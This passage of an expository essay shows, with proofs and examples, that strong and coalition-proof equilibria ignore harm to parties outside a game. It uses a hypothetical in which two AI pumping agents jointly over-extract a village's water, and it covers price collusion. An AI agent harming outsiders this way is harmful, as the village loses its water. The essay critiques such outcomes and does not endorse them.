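# Coalition-stable equilibria and harm to parties outside the game

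## Games, coalitions and the two tests of stability

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Its standard stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing course alone. But people who can talk to one another can also change course together, so game theorists have developed stricter tests. The two best known are strong equilibrium (1959) and coalition-proof equilibrium (1987). An outcome that passes either test is hard for the participants to leave. Neither test measures whether the outcome is good for everybody else, which has some practical importance now that companies let AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions on somebody's behalf) deal directly with one another.

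### The extraction example

Suppose two AI agents run the pumps of two companies that draw from the same aquifer, which also supplies a village's drinking water. Each agent chooses either Restrain or Extract. If both restrain, each agent gets 2 and the village loses nothing. If both extract, each agent gets 3 and the village loses 100. If they choose differently, their plans are incompatible and everyone gets 0. The figures are illustrative.

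| | Agent 2: Restrain | Agent 2: Extract |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Restrain** | 2, 2 (village 0) | 0, 0 (village 0) |
| **Agent 1: Extract** | 0, 0 (village 0) | 3, 3 (village −100) |

The two agents are the *players*, the parties whose choices and payoffs are written into the game. A *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, and players prefer higher payoffs. The village is an *outsider*, a party whom the outcome affects but whose welfare is not among the payoffs. Its losses are in brackets in the table because they play no part in the agents' choices. A *coalition* is any group of players that can choose its actions together, including the group of all players and, by convention, a single player. A *deviation* is a change of action by a player or coalition while all the other players keep theirs.

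A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome from which no single player gains by deviating. Restrain/Restrain is one, because an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. Extract/Extract is another, because an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 3. In a third, each agent extracts with probability 0.4, for an average payoff of 1.2. So we can't predict whether the village keeps its water just from knowing that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium. The two equilibria without randomising differ by 100 for the village.

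The payoffs describe what each agent acts to bring about, which may differ from what its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, wants. The payoff of 3 for joint extraction might be the company's profit. Or it might measure something the agent's designers treated as profit, such as litres sold this quarter, and a lawsuit next year might bankrupt the company. In that case the company is affected by the outcome but its welfare is missing from the payoffs, so by the definition above it is an outsider to the game its own agent is playing. Even an agent that serves its principal perfectly brings only the principal's interests into the game, so the village's interests count only if the principal cares about the village.

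### Coalition members, other players and outsiders

A coalition can hurt other players in the game as well as people outside it. A three-player game that Moreno and Wooders (1996) use for another purpose in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* shows the first kind of harm. Each player shows heads or tails. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and players 1 and 2 lose one each. It is a Nash equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to show heads and player 3 to show tails. If player 1 or player 2 switches alone, the coins still don't match, and if player 3 switches, they match and player 3 loses. But if players 1 and 2 switch to tails together, they each win a penny instead of losing one, and player 3 loses two pennies instead of winning two.

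Player 3 is not in the deviating coalition, so the four pennies that player 3 loses do not count against the deviation. But player 3 is still a player, with a payoff and a move. The obvious reply is to show heads, which makes players 1 and 2 lose again. A bystander fined whenever the three coins matched would have no such reply, and would be an outsider in the sense used here.

Platt (2008) surveyed the first kind of neglect, that of other players, in the theory of the *core*, the set of divisions of a gain that no group of participants could improve on by going its own way. In this theory, a group abandons the current arrangement without regard to what happens to the players it leaves behind, who sometimes have an incentive to stop the group from forming. Platt concludes that a procedure that produces exactly the core arrangements must either restrict what non-members can do or ensure that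 the group's departure does not harm them. Non-members pose this problem for the theory because they can act, which the village in the extraction example cannot do.

### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced the stricter of the two tests in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959). He restated it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), where an outcome is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can increase all its members' payoffs by changing their strategies while the other players keep theirs.

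In symbols, let $N$ be the set of players and let an outcome $a$ list one action for each of them. Write $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff at $a$. For a coalition $S$, write $(b_S, a_{-S})$ for the outcome in which the members of $S$ switch to the actions $b_S$ and everyone else keeps to $a$. Then $a$ is a strong equilibrium if no non-empty $S \subseteq N$ has a joint action $b_S$ with

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

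If $S$ is restricted to single players, this is the definition of Nash equilibrium, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The inequality is strict, so a member who would only break even counts as unwilling. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti and colleagues, 2015) also discusses a stricter version, the super strong equilibrium, which rules out deviations that benefit some members and leave the rest no worse off. It discusses a weaker version too, which considers only coalitions up to some size $k$, on the grounds that in practice only small groups may be able to get together.

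The coalitions to check in the extraction example are each agent alone and the pair. Neither agent can gain by deviating alone from Restrain/Restrain, but both gain 1 by moving together to Extract/Extract, so Restrain/Restrain is not a strong equilibrium. The random equilibrium, which gives each agent 1.2, fails for the same reason. No coalition can improve on Extract/Extract, because 3 is the highest payoff either agent can get anywhere in the table. Extract/Extract is therefore the only strong equilibrium, and under it the village loses 100. The agents' payoffs have the same structure as a textbook example in Gaskó, Lung and Dumitrescu (2014), *Computing Strong Nash Equilibria for Multiplayer Games*, where two players can coordinate on payoffs of 5 each or 4 each and only the outcome with 5 each is a strong equilibrium. That game is innocuous, and from the players' point of view the extraction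 example is no different.

### The pricing example

Two sellers of the same product each choose whether to hold a high price or undercut it. If both hold, they split the market and earn 5 each. If one undercuts, the undercutter makes all the sales and earns 10, while the other earns nothing. If both undercut, the price collapses and each earns 2.45. If either seller holds the high price, the buyers lose some amount $h$ compared with the low price.

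| | Seller 2: Hold | Seller 2: Undercut |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: Hold** | 5, 5 (buyers −h) | 0, 10 (buyers −h) |
| **Seller 1: Undercut** | 10, 0 (buyers −h) | 2.45, 2.45 (buyers 0) |

A seller who undercuts alone has to go only slightly below the rival's price, and the sellers' joint takings are still 10. The buyers therefore pay about as much as before and still lose $h$. They are outsiders because they have no choice or payoff in the table and automatically buy from whichever seller is cheaper.

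This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. A seller earns more by undercutting than by holding the high price, whether the rival holds (10 against 5) or undercuts (2.45 against 0). Mutual undercutting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even if the sellers can choose at random, and the only candidate for a strong equilibrium. But the two sellers can move together to the high price and earn 5 each instead of 2.45, so the pricing example has no strong equilibrium.

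Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, study a process in which coalitions, including single players, form one after another and deviate when every member gains. They show that the process either settles at a strong equilibrium or gets stuck in a closed cycle. In the pricing example, it cycles: the sellers move from mutual undercutting to an agreed high price, then one cheats and the other cuts its own price in response, which returns them to mutual undercutting. In the extraction example, the process ends at Extract/Extract from any starting point, provided that the pair gets its turn to move. Avrachenkov and Singh also let coalitions make occasional mistakes, and prove that the process continues to spend time at all the strong equilibria and in all the closed cycles as mistakes become rarer.

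### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Mutual undercutting fails for an unsatisfying reason. The deviation that defeats it is an agreement to hold the high price, but each seller would break that agreement as soon as it took effect, to get 10 instead of 5. If neither seller can bind itself, neither has a reason to take the proposal seriously.

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) developed its test for this setting, in which players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement then has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no smaller group within it could gain by breaking it through another agreement that is itself self-enforcing. This definition is recursive, so it starts with one player and builds up to larger groups.

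For a coalition $S$ and an outcome $a$, consider the smaller game that remains when everyone outside $S$ is fixed at their part of $a$ and only the members of $S$ still choose. Call it $G_S(a)$. Then:

1. In a game with one player, an outcome is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest payoff available.
2. In a game with $n$ players, once the definition is in place for all smaller games, an outcome $a$ is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $S$ smaller than the whole group, the members' part of $a$ is coalition-proof in $G_S(a)$.
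3. An outcome $a$ of that game is a *coalition-proof equilibrium* if it is self-enforcing and there is no other self-enforcing outcome $a'$ with $u_i(a') > u_i(a)$ for every player $i$.

In a two-player game, the only smaller coalitions are single players, so an agreement is self-enforcing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. A coalition-proof equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players. In the extraction example, Extract/Extract is again the only one that qualifies, since Restrain/Restrain and the random equilibrium both give the agents lower payoffs. In the pricing example, mutual undercutting is coalition-proof because it is the only Nash equilibrium. Both sellers would earn more by keeping the price high, but that agreement is not self-enforcing, so the test does not consider it.

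The middle step starts to matter with three players. In the coin example, players 1 and 2 are on heads and player 3 is on tails. To test whether this outcome is self-enforcing, we fix player 3 at tails and look at the game that remains for the other two. In that game, heads/heads gives each player −1 and tails/tails gives each +1, and neither would deviate from tails/tails on their own. So heads/heads is not coalition-proof in the smaller game, and the original outcome is therefore not self-enforcing in the full game.

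Moreno and Wooders prove that an outcome is coalition-proof exactly when no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a further profitable deviation that is itself self-enforcing. Every strong equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof, since no coalition has a profitable deviation from it, self-enforcing or not.

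The equivalent version also shows that only groups inside the deviating coalition can undo its plan. This restriction is debatable because it excludes the threat that a member might betray the coalition by teaming up with a player outside it, which may be the most likely way for a plan to fail in a real negotiation.

Which of the two tests fits a given case depends largely on whether a coalition can enforce its agreement. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applied the coalition-proof test to competing oligopolists, among other cases. The test suits firms that cannot enforce a secret price agreement in court. If sellers could bind themselves, they could make the joint move to the high price that the strong test allows and the coalition-proof test dismisses. Enforcement hardly matters in the extraction example, because neither agent has any reason to break an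 agreement to extract.

### What the tests guarantee the players

In a strong equilibrium, the coalition of all players has no profitable deviation, so no other outcome is better for every player. This makes the outcome *weakly Pareto efficient* for the players. Braggion and colleagues point out that the same holds for each coalition, given what the other players are doing. The strong test can rule out many Nash equilibria, as in a game that Gaskó and colleagues use to try out their search algorithm. Each player picks an effort between 0 and 10 and receives the lowest effort anybody picked minus half of their own. Every common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone puts in more effort gets nothing for it, and one who puts in less lowers everyone's payoff. Only the level 10, which is best for all of them, is a strong equilibrium.

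Conversely, a Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto efficient must be strong if there are only two players, since the only coalitions are the single players and the pair. Contrary to a remark by Gaskó and colleagues, this can fail with three players, as the coin game shows. Its payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so no outcome can be better than another for all three players, and every outcome is efficient. Yet players 1 and 2 can both gain by jointly deviating from the Nash equilibrium described above.

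Coalition-proof equilibria need not be efficient, even for the players. In the pricing example, the sellers earn 4.90 in total when they could have earned 10. Mutual undercutting, which the sellers would call a failure to cooperate, keeps prices down. If we put sellers and buyers on one scale, it is the better outcome overall whenever $h$ is greater than 5.10. On a similar scale, Extract/Extract totals −94 and Restrain/Restrain totals 4, although Extract/Extract is efficient for the players. Neither test uses these wider totals.

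### How often such equilibria exist

A game with finitely many players and actions always has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but it often has no strong equilibrium, as in the pricing example. Braggion and colleagues note the standard complaint that strong equilibrium is too demanding because it allows players unlimited private communication. How often games lack a strong equilibrium depends on which games count as typical, but for games with randomly drawn payoffs, we can combine two results to get a fairly definite answer.

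Braggion and colleagues proved that games with a strong equilibrium in which somebody randomises have measure zero, so a game drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one. In a two-player game, both players are willing to mix, and no joint move helps them both, only if the payoff pairs of all the outcomes they mix over lie on a straight line that does not slope upwards. Even a tiny change to one payoff can move them off that line. In practice, then, a strong equilibrium has to be a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

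*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025) cites a result by Rinott and Scarsini on games whose payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. As the number of players or actions grows, the distribution of the number of non-random Nash equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The probability that a game has none therefore approaches $1/e$, or about 37 percent, so a large random game has a strong equilibrium at most about 63 percent of the time.

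With many players, the true figure must be far lower than this cap. Suppose there are ten players with two actions each, and take any non-random Nash equilibrium. Each player's payoff there is the higher of two random draws. If two players deviate together, each gets a fresh draw, which beats the old payoff with probability 1/3, so both gain with probability 1/9. On average, then, five of the 45 possible pairs could gain by deviating, not counting groups of three or more.

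Real games are not random draws, and one important kind always has a strong equilibrium. If all players have the same payoff in every outcome, as in the extraction example, the outcome with the highest payoff is a strong equilibrium because nobody can get more than the maximum. Strong equilibria are plentiful when players' interests coincide but become scarce as those interests conflict, so we should expect a coalition-stable outcome to exist particularly when agents have closely matching goals, whatever its effect on third parties.

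Coalition-proof equilibria exist more often, at least in small games. Every two-player game has one, because it has a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players. Three-player games may have none, and the coin game is an example. Moreno and Wooders show that players 1 and 2 can upset both of its non-random Nash equilibria in the way described above, and also the one in which all three players toss fair coins. In that equilibrium, players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average, and they could break even by both showing heads.

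Players can sometimes reach a stable outcome by coordinating their randomness. Suppose one coin toss decides for players 1 and 2 together, so that they always match, while player 3 still chooses at random. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no coalition can gain by deviating. But Moreno and Wooders give another three-player game, taken from Einy and Peleg, that has no coalition-proof equilibrium even when the players can coordinate in this way. They also prove that if repeatedly eliminating actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the others do leaves a single outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. Mutual undercutting meets this condition after one round of elimination.

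Finding a strong equilibrium, or showing that none exists, is also computationally hard. With $n$ players there are $2^n - 1$ coalitions to consider, more than a thousand for ten players and more than a million for twenty. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. For two players, however, Braggion and colleagues give an algorithm that solves even the hard cases quickly on average after a small random change to the payoffs.

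### The outcome that coalitions have least reason to leave

If perfectly stable outcomes are so often missing, one might settle for the most stable outcome there is. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation*, take this route. Their *minimum average-strong equilibrium* is a plan $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each outcome, as though a mediator drew an outcome and told every player their part in it. For each coalition, and each joint action that it might switch to, they work out the gain per member. The equilibrium is the plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible:

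$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{S,\, b_S}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) - u_i(a) \,\big].$$

A plan of this kind always exists. Averaging the members' gains makes the measure more demanding than Aumann's in one respect, because a coalition's average gain can be positive even if one member loses. Averaging is right if members can compensate each other with *transfers*, payments of money or anything else of value that change what someone chooses. If the minimum is zero, no coalition can profit by deviating, even if its members share the gains afterwards.

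In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. Under their plan, a coin toss decides which player defects. The players' payoffs then sum to 1.0, compared with 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium, but a single player could gain 0.1 by always defecting. The Stag Hunt has two Nash equilibria, one of which is better for both players. Standard learning algorithms converged to the worse equilibrium, and the new method converged to the better one.

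The computation can be written directly as a linear program, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of players. Liu and colleagues prove that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard when the only coalitions are single players. Their algorithm repeatedly runs one program that proposes plans against another that searches for the most profitable deviation, then averages the results. The computation it needs grows exponentially only with a measure of how interdependent the players are, roughly the extent to which many players' actions affect the same payoffs. Liu and colleagues also ran standard learning algorithms on larger random games in which payoffs come from pairwise interactions. As those games grew, pairs of players could gain more and more by jointly deviating from the outcomes the algorithms reached. This is some reason to think that when many agents learn separately,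 the result may not last once they begin to communicate.

Liu and colleagues present the higher total in the prisoner's dilemma as a gain in social welfare, by which they mean the sum of the players' payoffs. That sum leaves out harm to anyone outside the game, as their equilibrium shows in the two examples above. In the extraction example, the equilibrium is Extract/Extract, with a largest average gain of zero. In the pricing example, let $q$ be the probability that exactly one seller undercuts, with the roles equally likely, and let both undercut the rest of the time. A seller who switches to always undercutting gains 2.45 whenever it would have held the high price, or $1.225q$ on average. If the pair moves to the high price whenever both would have undercut, each gains 2.55, or $2.55(1-q)$ on average. The larger of these two average gains is smallest when they are equal, at $q \approx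 0.68$, and adding some chance that both sellers hold raises this minimum. The largest average gain falls from 2.55 under mutual undercutting to about 0.83, and each seller's expected earnings rise from 2.45 to about 4.17. The buyers, who lost nothing under mutual undercutting, now lose $h$ about two times in three.

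## Why the tests do not register harm to outsiders

In the extraction example, Extract/Extract is the only strong equilibrium and the only coalition-proof one whether the village loses 100, loses 100 million, or benefits from joint extraction. A few short proofs show why, and those without a named source are original.

### The loss can be any size

Liu and colleagues describe a game by its players, their available actions, their payoff functions, and the coalitions that can form. This description does not include the outsider's welfare at outcome $a$, written $w(a)$, and neither test uses it. The strong test compares each coalition member's payoff before and after a deviation. The coalition-proof test takes more steps, but each step also compares a player's payoffs at two outcomes. Replacing $w$ with any other function, without changing the game, changes none of these comparisons and so leaves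 both sets of equilibria the same. For any number $L$, then, there is a version of the extraction example in which the village loses more than $L$ at the only stable outcome.

The players' gain need not be large either. If joint extraction gave each agent 2.01 instead of 3, it would still be the only outcome to pass either test. As long as nobody randomises, the tests depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) builds games from such rankings, without numerical payoffs. A ranking shows that an agent prefers joint extraction but not by how much, so it contains no quantity to weigh against the village's loss. Liu and colleagues' own equilibrium does depend on amounts, but only the amounts the players gain.

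The proof holds the players' payoffs fixed, but harm to outsiders can change those payoffs. A village that loses its water may sue, or its neighbours may boycott the two companies, and a larger loss makes both more likely. The agents' payoffs from extraction would then fall, perhaps below 2. In that case the agents are playing a different game, and extraction is unstable because of the expected cost to the companies. A loss has no such effect if nobody can turn it into a cost for the players, because the victims are too poor to sue or find out too late.

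### A stricter test can remove the harmless outcome

A more demanding test can leave only the outcome that is worst for outsiders. In the extraction example, the village loses nothing in one Nash equilibrium, 16 on average in another, and 100 in the third. Both stricter tests rule out the first two and leave only the third. This is because the agents prefer Extract/Extract and neither would break an agreement to play it.

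Any outcome that passes a stricter test also passes the weaker ones, so a stricter test can remove stable outcomes but can't add any. If any remain, the worst of them for the outsider is no worse than the worst one before. But the stricter test may remove the outcome that was best for the outsider. For the village, the worst case stays at −100 while the best case drops from 0 to −100.

If the agents can't coordinate, a custom or a published recommendation to show restraint may be enough to protect the village, because an agent that expects the other to follow it has no reason to deviate. Once the agents can talk to each other, they have a reason to drop the recommendation together, so it needs to be enforced.

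A theorem by Crescenzi helps explain how the stricter tests discard such outcomes. Crescenzi shows that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies a set of four axioms, and that any concept that keeps some Nash equilibria and rejects others must violate *joint dominance*, *merging consistency*, or both. Joint dominance requires that if each player has an action that is best whatever the others do, those actions together count as a solution. Merging consistency applies to two smaller versions of a game, each made by deleting some of the players' actions, such that every action survives in at least one version. It requires that any outcome that solves both versions also solve the full game.

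Strong equilibrium violates merging consistency in the extraction example. If only agent 1 can extract, Restrain/Restrain is a strong equilibrium, because the only alternative gives both agents a payoff of 0. The same is true if only agent 2 can extract, but not if both can. An inspector who examined each agent separately, with the other held to Restrain, would find no incentive to extract and would miss the incentive to extract together.

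In the pricing example, strong equilibrium violates joint dominance instead, because it rules out mutual undercutting even though undercutting is each seller's dominant choice. The outcome it rules out is again the best one for the outsiders, who here are the buyers.

### Listing the outsider as a player

The agents' game omits the village's losses. Adding them does not change which equilibria are coalition-stable if every member of a deviating coalition must gain strictly. To add them, we make the village a third player (a *dummy*, in Crescenzi's term) with payoff $w$, whose only action is to do nothing, and let coalitions include it.

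For strong equilibrium, take any outcome $a$ and suppose that a coalition containing the village has a profitable deviation from it. The village cannot change anything alone, so the coalition has other members. Call them $S$ and their new joint action $b_S$. The deviation is profitable if

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) > u_i(a) \ \text{ for every } i \in S, \quad \text{and} \quad w(b_S, a_{-S}) > w(a).$$

The members of $S$ can carry out the same deviation without the village, and the first condition guarantees that they all gain. So if a coalition that includes the village can upset an outcome, a coalition without it can too. The original coalitions also keep all their deviations, so the set of strong equilibria is the same with and without the village.

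In the extraction example, the village would join a coalition that moved from Extract/Extract to Restrain/Restrain, but each agent would lose 1 by joining. The village would refuse to join a move from Restrain/Restrain to Extract/Extract, but the two agents can make that move without it.

Game theorists have published one half of this result in a more general form. Peleg and Tijs (1996), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms*, characterised strong and coalition-proof equilibrium partly by an axiom called *consistency*. It requires that if some players commit to their part of a solution and leave, the rest of the solution still solves the game among those who remain. A village with a single action is committed from the start, so any equilibrium of the game with the village is also one of the game without it. The converse needs a separate argument, such as the one above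 for strong equilibrium. Ray (2000), in *Consistency, dummy and independence of irrelevant strategies for strategic games*, showed that consistency implies a weak version of an axiom about dummies but not the full one.

The proof for coalition-proof equilibrium uses induction on the number of players, starting from one, to match the recursive definition. It relies on the strict inequality in the definition's last step.

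1. Start with one agent and the village. The agent must choose one of its best actions, and the village has no choice to make. No other self-enforcing outcome can be better for the agent, so the coalition-proof outcomes are the ones the agent would have chosen alone.
2. Suppose that adding the village makes no difference to any game with fewer than $n$ agents, and consider a game with $n$ agents and the village. A self-enforcing outcome has to be coalition-proof for every smaller coalition. The $n$ agents without the village are now one of these smaller coalitions, so the outcome must already be coalition-proof in the original game.
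3. Coalitions made up of the village and some of the agents add no further condition, because by assumption the village makes no difference to them. The self-enforcing outcomes of the enlarged game are therefore exactly the coalition-proof equilibria of the original game.
4. It remains to discard any of these outcomes that another improves on for everybody. None of them improves on another for all $n$ agents, or the original test would have discarded the worse one. So they all survive.

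The result depends on the strict inequality. The super strong equilibrium that Braggion and colleagues discuss uses a weaker rule, under which a coalition also deviates if some members gain and the others neither gain nor lose. If a coalition containing the village can deviate under this rule and any other member gains, the other members could have deviated without the village. Including the village therefore adds only deviations in which the village gains and no other member gains or loses.

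For example, suppose Extract/Extract and Restrain/Restrain both give each agent 2. If the village is not on the list, both outcomes pass the test under the weaker rule. Adding the village makes Extract/Extract fail, because all three can move to Restrain/Restrain, which leaves the agents at 2 and spares the village its loss of 100. But if Extract/Extract gives each agent 2.01, it passes again and Restrain/Restrain fails, even with the village on the list.

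Exact ties are unlikely when payoffs are profits measured to the penny, but they are common when agents have goals that they either achieve or don't. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) uses games of this second kind to model systems of AI agents. An agent that only has to deliver a contracted volume of water is indifferent among all the ways of delivering it. Listing the village could then matter a good deal on paper, but the rule assumes that an indifferent agent does what the village wants, and nothing in the agent's own goal gives it a reason to.

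Transfers would make a larger difference. If the coalition's members can share their gains, only the total matters. A move by all three from Extract/Extract to Restrain/Restrain changes their payoffs by −1, −1 and +100, a total gain of 98. But the agents would find this move attractive only if the village can actually pay them. The result would also not apply if the village had an action that could block the agents' plan, since the proof assumes that the village can do nothing.

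### Harm between coalitions

Game theory does have a well-developed treatment of harm that one group causes another. In the simplest cooperative games, each coalition has a fixed worth, which its members divide. In the *partition function game*, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, a coalition's worth also depends on how the remaining players have grouped themselves. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) distinguishes positive externalities, where a coalition benefits when other coalitions merge, from negative externalities, where their merger hurts it.

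These effects matter to stability because they change what a group can expect if it leaves. Suppose three water companies have an agreement that gives each of them 3. Company 1 earns 4 by leaving if the other two then act separately, but only 1 if they stay together and pump against it. If it thinks they will stay together with probability $p$, it expects $4 - 3p$ from leaving, which is more than 3 only when $p$ is below one third. The 2026 paper makes the core depend on such beliefs, so a division is in the core if no coalition expects to do better by leaving. The two extreme cases are a belief that all the other players will act alone and a belief that they will all form one coalition.

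So company 1 is vulnerable to what the others do, and the theory counts its losses in full. But company 1 is a player, with a worth of its own and an agreement it can leave. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) defines an externality as a difference in a coalition's value between two ways of grouping the other players, where every grouping divides up only the set of players. By this definition, draining a non-player's well is not an externality. The word "outsiders" can hide this exclusion, because in *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms with linear technologies* (2016) it refers to players who have stayed out of a coalition and whose actions affect that coalition's worth.

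Adding the village to a partition function game would give it a worth but little protection. The core guarantees each player at least what it expects to get by itself, which for a village without a pump is whatever water the companies leave in the aquifer.

In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues attribute negative externalities between software agents to shared resources and conflicting goals, and positive ones to partly overlapping goals. They leave these effects out of their model and look for the grouping with the highest total value for the agents. A coalition's value is the money it receives from outside the system minus the cost of the resources it uses, so people outside the system count as a source of income. The paper also mentions possible antitrust penalties as a cost of forming a coalition. Harm to buyers can therefore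 add to the sellers' costs if a regulator notices it.

Taking the other players' reactions into account can make things worse for outsiders. Gutierrez and colleagues study a version of the core in which a coalition deviates only if it would benefit no matter what the remaining players did. In the pricing example, each seller earns 5 at the high price. A seller who undercuts earns 10 if the other holds, but only 2.45 if the other undercuts too, so the seller isn't certain to gain and the deviation doesn't count. The two sellers also cannot both earn more than 5 by moving together. The high price is the only outcome without randomising that survives. Mutual undercutting fails because both sellers gain by returning to the high price, and if only one seller undercuts, the other is sure to gain by doing the same. The high price, which costs the buyers $h$, is therefore stable because of how the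 other seller, who is a player, might react.

### Prediction and approval

A game theorist could fairly object that the tests were never meant to detect harm to outsiders. Equilibrium concepts are meant to predict what players will do, or which agreements they can keep. For that purpose, Bernheim and colleagues did not need to ask whether an agreement was good for anyone else.

The objection is right about what the concepts are for, but anyone who makes it must also accept that a proof of stability is no evidence of safety for outsiders. This needs saying because the literature often describes stable outcomes approvingly. Bernheim and colleagues call their agreements "efficient", Gutierrez and colleagues write that coalitions eliminate "undesirable equilibria", and Sandholm and colleagues maximise "social welfare". All of these are judgements from the players' point of view. A reader who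 takes "efficient" to mean good for everyone affected will misread the result when the outcome harms someone outside the game.

If a test does predict well, its result for the extraction example is a warning that the village is likely to be harmed. We can use the test to find out which outcomes are likely to last, then assess those outcomes separately with the village included. Gutierrez and colleagues formalize this approach as *rational verification*. An analyst writes down a property in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, and checks whether it holds in some or all of the stable outcomes. The property can concern any feature of the modelled system, for example that the village's well never runs dry. In the extraction example, this property holds in some but not all Nash equilibria, and in no strong equilibrium. The check can take a very long time to compute,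 though. For some versions of the problem, the known upper bound on computing time is triply exponential in the size of the input.

Liu and colleagues also treat stability and welfare separately. They compute the highest total payoff the players can reach if no single player may gain more than a fixed amount by deviating. If the village's welfare were added to that total, Restrain/Restrain would have the highest total, 4. It would be allowed even if the permitted gain were zero, because neither agent gains by deviating alone.

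But if the limit also applies to the pair's average gain, protecting the village more requires permitting a larger gain. Let the permitted gain be $e$, between 0 and 1. The best plan is for both agents to restrain with probability $e$ and both to extract otherwise. Each agent would gain $e$ on average by always extracting, and the village loses $100(1-e)$ on average. A permitted gain of 0.1 therefore saves the village only 10. To save all 100, the designer has to choose a plan that each agent would gain 1 by abandoning, and rely on something other than their payoffs to keep them to it.

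### When stability helps outsiders

The tests' failure to register harm to outsiders does not imply that stable outcomes usually cause it. The invariance proof works in both directions, so neither test favours harmful outcomes over harmless ones. The players' joint gain can come at an outsider's expense only if their interests conflict with the outsider's.

The dependence on conflict is easiest to see when the players' payoffs are equal in each outcome. Only outcomes with the highest common payoff can then pass either test, because the players would leave any other outcome together. Every stable outcome is therefore the best in the game for an outsider whose welfare rises with the players' payoff, and the worst for one whose welfare falls as that payoff rises. Suppose that Extract in the extraction example instead meant filtering the water, so that the agents earned 3 each and the village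 gained 100. The agents would then benefit the village by jointly leaving an equilibrium in which neither filters because the other doesn't.

Interests are often mixed, as in a game from Moreno and Wooders about two firms that might enter a market with room for only one. If both enter, each loses 2. If one enters, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and loses 1/2 on average. The firms can do better by first announcing their intentions. With probability 3/4, each firm says that it will enter, and otherwise it says that it will stay out. If exactly one says that it will enter, both do as they said. If not, each enters with probability 1/2 as before. This reduces the average loss to 5/16 each.

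Moreno and Wooders leave out the customers, but we can infer the effect on them from the paper's figures. When the firms talk, the chance that neither serves the market falls from 8/32 to 5/32, and so does the chance that both compete in it. Customers therefore gain exactly when having one supplier instead of none is worth more to them than having two instead of one. This is plausible for a rural water supply, but less so for a product with close substitutes.

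In some systems, a coalition can never gain at another player's expense. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) analyses users who compete to transmit over a shared network, with a manager whose own transmission rate depends on theirs. The paper proves that if a group of users can gain by changing its behaviour together, the change does not hurt the other users. The proof covers only players, not people outside the network, but it shows that interests can align because of a system's rules as well as by luck.

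In the pricing example, the buyers' interests conflict with the sellers', since the high price that would benefit both sellers costs the buyers $h$. The buyers still do well under the coalition-proof test, but only because sellers who meet just once would undercut each other. The size of $h$ does not affect this result, and the buyers may lose this protection if the sellers can sign an enforceable contract or meet often enough to punish undercutting.

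## Price cartels and lobbying: stable bargains that others pay for

Most real sellers compete repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for undercutting. In the pricing example, this threat can be enough to make the high price self-enforcing, at the buyers' expense. In lobbying, the bargainers also pay one another, and a theorem links the resulting deals directly to coalition-proofness.

### Repeating the pricing example

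Suppose the two sellers set prices every week, with no known final week, and each sees what the other charged. A seller values a payoff of 1 next week at $\delta$ today. This *discount factor* is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient seller. Both sellers follow what the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the grim strategy. They keep the price high until somebody undercuts, and then undercut forever.

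Holding for ever is worth $5/(1-\delta)$ to each seller. Undercutting brings 10 this week and 2.45 in every later week. Neither seller gains by undercutting if

$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 10 + \frac{2.45\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{10-5}{10-2.45} \approx 0.66.$$

The condition requires little patience, since an interest rate of 5 percent a year gives a weekly discount factor of about 0.999. It is more likely to fail because the market may soon disappear or because undercutting is hard to detect. If a rival takes $k$ weeks to notice, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.66$, so software that checks competitors' prices every hour makes collusion easier to sustain.

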